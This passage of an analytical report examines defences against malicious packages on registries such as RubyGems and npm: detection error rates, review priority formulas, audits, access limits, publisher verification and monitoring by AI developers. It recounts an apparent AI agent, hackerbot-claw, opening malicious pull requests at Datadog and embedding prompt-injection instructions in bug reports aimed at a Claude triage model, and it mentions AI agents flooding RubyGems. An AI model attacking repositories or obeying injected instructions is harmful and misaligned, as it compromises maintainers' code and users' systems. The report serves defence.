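The first three rows come from the same test, so they can be compared with one another, but Datadog measured BewAIre on its own collection. None of these tests gives a separate rate for malware written by an AI, so they can't show whether such malware is harder to catch. Researchers could find out by labelling AI-written malware in future collections.

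### Why small error rates matter

A false alarm rate of 1.5% sounds low, but harmless packages greatly outnumber malicious ones. Ryan and colleagues estimate the ratio on PyPI at about 73 to 1. Suppose a registry receives 7,400 packages, of which 100 are malicious. At IntelGuard's rates, it would flag 94 of the malicious packages and about 108 of the 7,300 harmless ones:

Share of alarms that are correct = 94 ÷ (94 + 108) ≈ 47%

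In Guo and colleagues' test, where nearly half of the packages were malicious, the figure was 98%. The estimate for a real registry may be too pessimistic, because the harmless packages in the test were popular, and popular packages tend to set off more false alarms.

Haught's *How RubyGems.org Protects Our Community's Critical OSS Infrastructure* reports that the RubyGems team finds 70% to 80% of malicious packages before anyone reports them, and that about 95% of the packages it flags prove legitimate. The team removed about one malicious or spam package a week at the time, so it probably had to check around 20 flagged packages a week. A small team can manage that in a normal week, but could hardly keep up with a flood of 2,000 packages in two days.

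Small tests are weak evidence about false alarm rates. *Preflight* (2026), a system that checks a package's behaviour before it runs, raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages. A system with a true false alarm rate of 3% would still get that result about one time in twenty, and at that rate it would raise about 900 false alarms a day on npm.

Running the models is relatively cheap. Doutre and colleagues estimate 2.5 cents for a package of typical size and about 7 cents for a large one. At 2.5 cents each, checking the 30,000 packages that npm receives daily would cost $750 a day. Checking the alarms costs more because it takes people. The defence company Helsing sends a package to a security engineer after two AI models have judged it malicious. Helsing's *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* reports that smaller open models created too many false alarms to be useful.

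### AI-assisted review and audits for Ruby

The Ruby community has few expert reviewers and is trying to use their time well. On 23 April 2026, its security team sent its first report based on AI-assisted scanning to the maintainers of Nokogiri, a widely used package for reading web pages. Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Ruby’s defenses with AI* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 found a flaw that could make a program hang. A person confirmed the flaw before sending the report, and the maintainers fixed it.

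The flaw was an accident, and one accepted report is not a detection rate. Alpha-Omega, the open-source security project that pays for the work, gives no figures for missed flaws or false alarms. The scans look for mistakes that an attacker could exploit, so they are only indirect evidence about finding code that somebody planted. RubyGems hosts about 190,000 packages, and the team has to choose which to examine. RubyGems' *Security Engineers in Residence* gives the formula:

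Priority = Criticality × (1 − Risk) × Maintenance

Criticality measures how much other software depends on a package. The "Risk" score is 1 for a package that looks safe and 0 for one that looks dangerous. Maintenance ranges from 0.925 for a healthy project to 1.25 for an abandoned one. A healthy package with a criticality of 0.9 and a "Risk" score of 0.6 has a priority of 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) × 0.925, or about 0.33. A new, little-used package might have a criticality of 0.05 and a "Risk" score of 0.2, which gives a priority of about 0.04 even though it looks more dangerous.

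Reviewing the most-used packages first protects the most users, but an AI's newly published program would be near the bottom of the list. RubyGems acknowledges that the review programme does not yet cover less-used packages. Scanning every upload fills part of the gap, and maintainers can ask for a review.

Ruby Central's *Strengthening Security for the Ruby Ecosystem*, which announced a grant for this work in June 2026, calls people "the scarce part". A person verifies everything before the team sends it to maintainers.

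Independent audits go deeper but cost more. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ruby ecosystem's central package repository* (2024) reports 33 issues found in the registry's own software over five engineer-weeks. Auditing every package this way would be impossible. Mensfeld's *RubyGems on the watch* puts the changes published on RubyGems at more than 7.5 million lines a month. At 2,000 lines a day for 20 days a month, reading them would take nearly 190 reviewers, far more than RubyGems could afford. Ruby Central's *Ruby Shield* describes one major source of its funding, $1 million from the e-commerce company Shopify over the four years to June 2026. Audits therefore make most sense for registries, build systems and the few packages on which thousands of others depend.

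### Limits that hold when detection fails

In February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, targeted nine repositories belonging to six organisations. At Datadog, it faced both the company's AI reviewer, BewAIre, and its access limits. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that BewAIre raised an alert about 33 seconds after the account opened a malicious pull request.

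That was fast for a reviewer, but an automated workflow had already tried to run the submitted code. The first attempt failed. In a second pull request 18 minutes later, the code ran within 15 seconds. The agent then added a harmless change on a separate branch, but Datadog's rules kept it from altering the main code or the releases, and it couldn't reach any important passwords. Datadog repaired the workflow the same day.

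The agent also submitted two bug reports containing instructions for the Claude model that sorts Datadog's incoming reports. Claude recognised and ignored the instructions, but one success is limited reassurance. Amazon expects attackers to target AI reviewers more often. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 21.7% chance of succeeding against Opus 4.6. They advise giving an AI reviewer only the tools it needs, keeping passwords away from it, and treating its output as untrusted.

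Ordinary users have much less protection, because a package they install runs "with your privileges", as RubyGems warns in its security guide. Registries can narrow this access while affecting few legitimate packages. For example, npm recently decided to block the scripts that packages run during installation by default. Guo and colleagues cite a finding that only 2.2% of npm packages run such scripts, whereas 82% of the malicious versions in their collection did.

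Tighter limits are harder to apply to OpenClaw and other programs that need broad access to be useful. A reasonable compromise is to grant access for one task at a time and require approval for actions that are hard to undo.

### Publishers who can be held to account

A registry could require every publisher to be a verified person or organisation that accepts responsibility for what any AI agent publishes in its name. RubyGems went four months without knowing whose agents had flooded it, which such a rule might have prevented.

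Identity checks would be a problem for the many volunteers who work under pseudonyms, some for their own safety, and registries would have to store sensitive documents. The checks can also fail. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*, reports that the company's count of job applications from these suspected operatives has roughly doubled in a year, and that AI makes false work histories harder to spot. A registry with a few volunteers will have the same problem, since even a company that interviews its applicants does.

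Registries could limit the burden of verification by requiring it only for publishers whose packages have many users, and by letting an organisation vouch for a volunteer without revealing their name. Registries would still need to review the software, because a verified publisher can turn malicious or lose control of their account.

Maintainers also need to know who is contacting them. The Ruby security team publishes its members' account names and promises never to ask a maintainer to install software or run a command. This promise could help a maintainer recognise an attack like the fake software update that compromised axios.

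### Monitoring by AI developers

AI developers can see what outsiders can't, including an agent's instructions, its written reasoning and every action it takes. They can also block an action before it takes effect, as Anthropic's newer monitors do.

One objection to this monitoring is that developers are checking themselves. OpenAI publicly confirmed the RubyGems incident only after outside researchers published their evidence. Independent investigators could test the monitors and examine the records of serious incidents, as METR is due to do for the UK test. Developers could also agree to notify a registry within a fixed time after finding that their agents have published software on it. Monitoring uses computing power and may expose customers' confidential work, so developers could start by monitoring actions that affect outsiders, such as opening accounts, submitting code and publishing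 packages.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, other people can run it on computers that its developer can't monitor. A company that rents out those computers may notice unusual activity, but registries, maintainers and users must do most of the checking.
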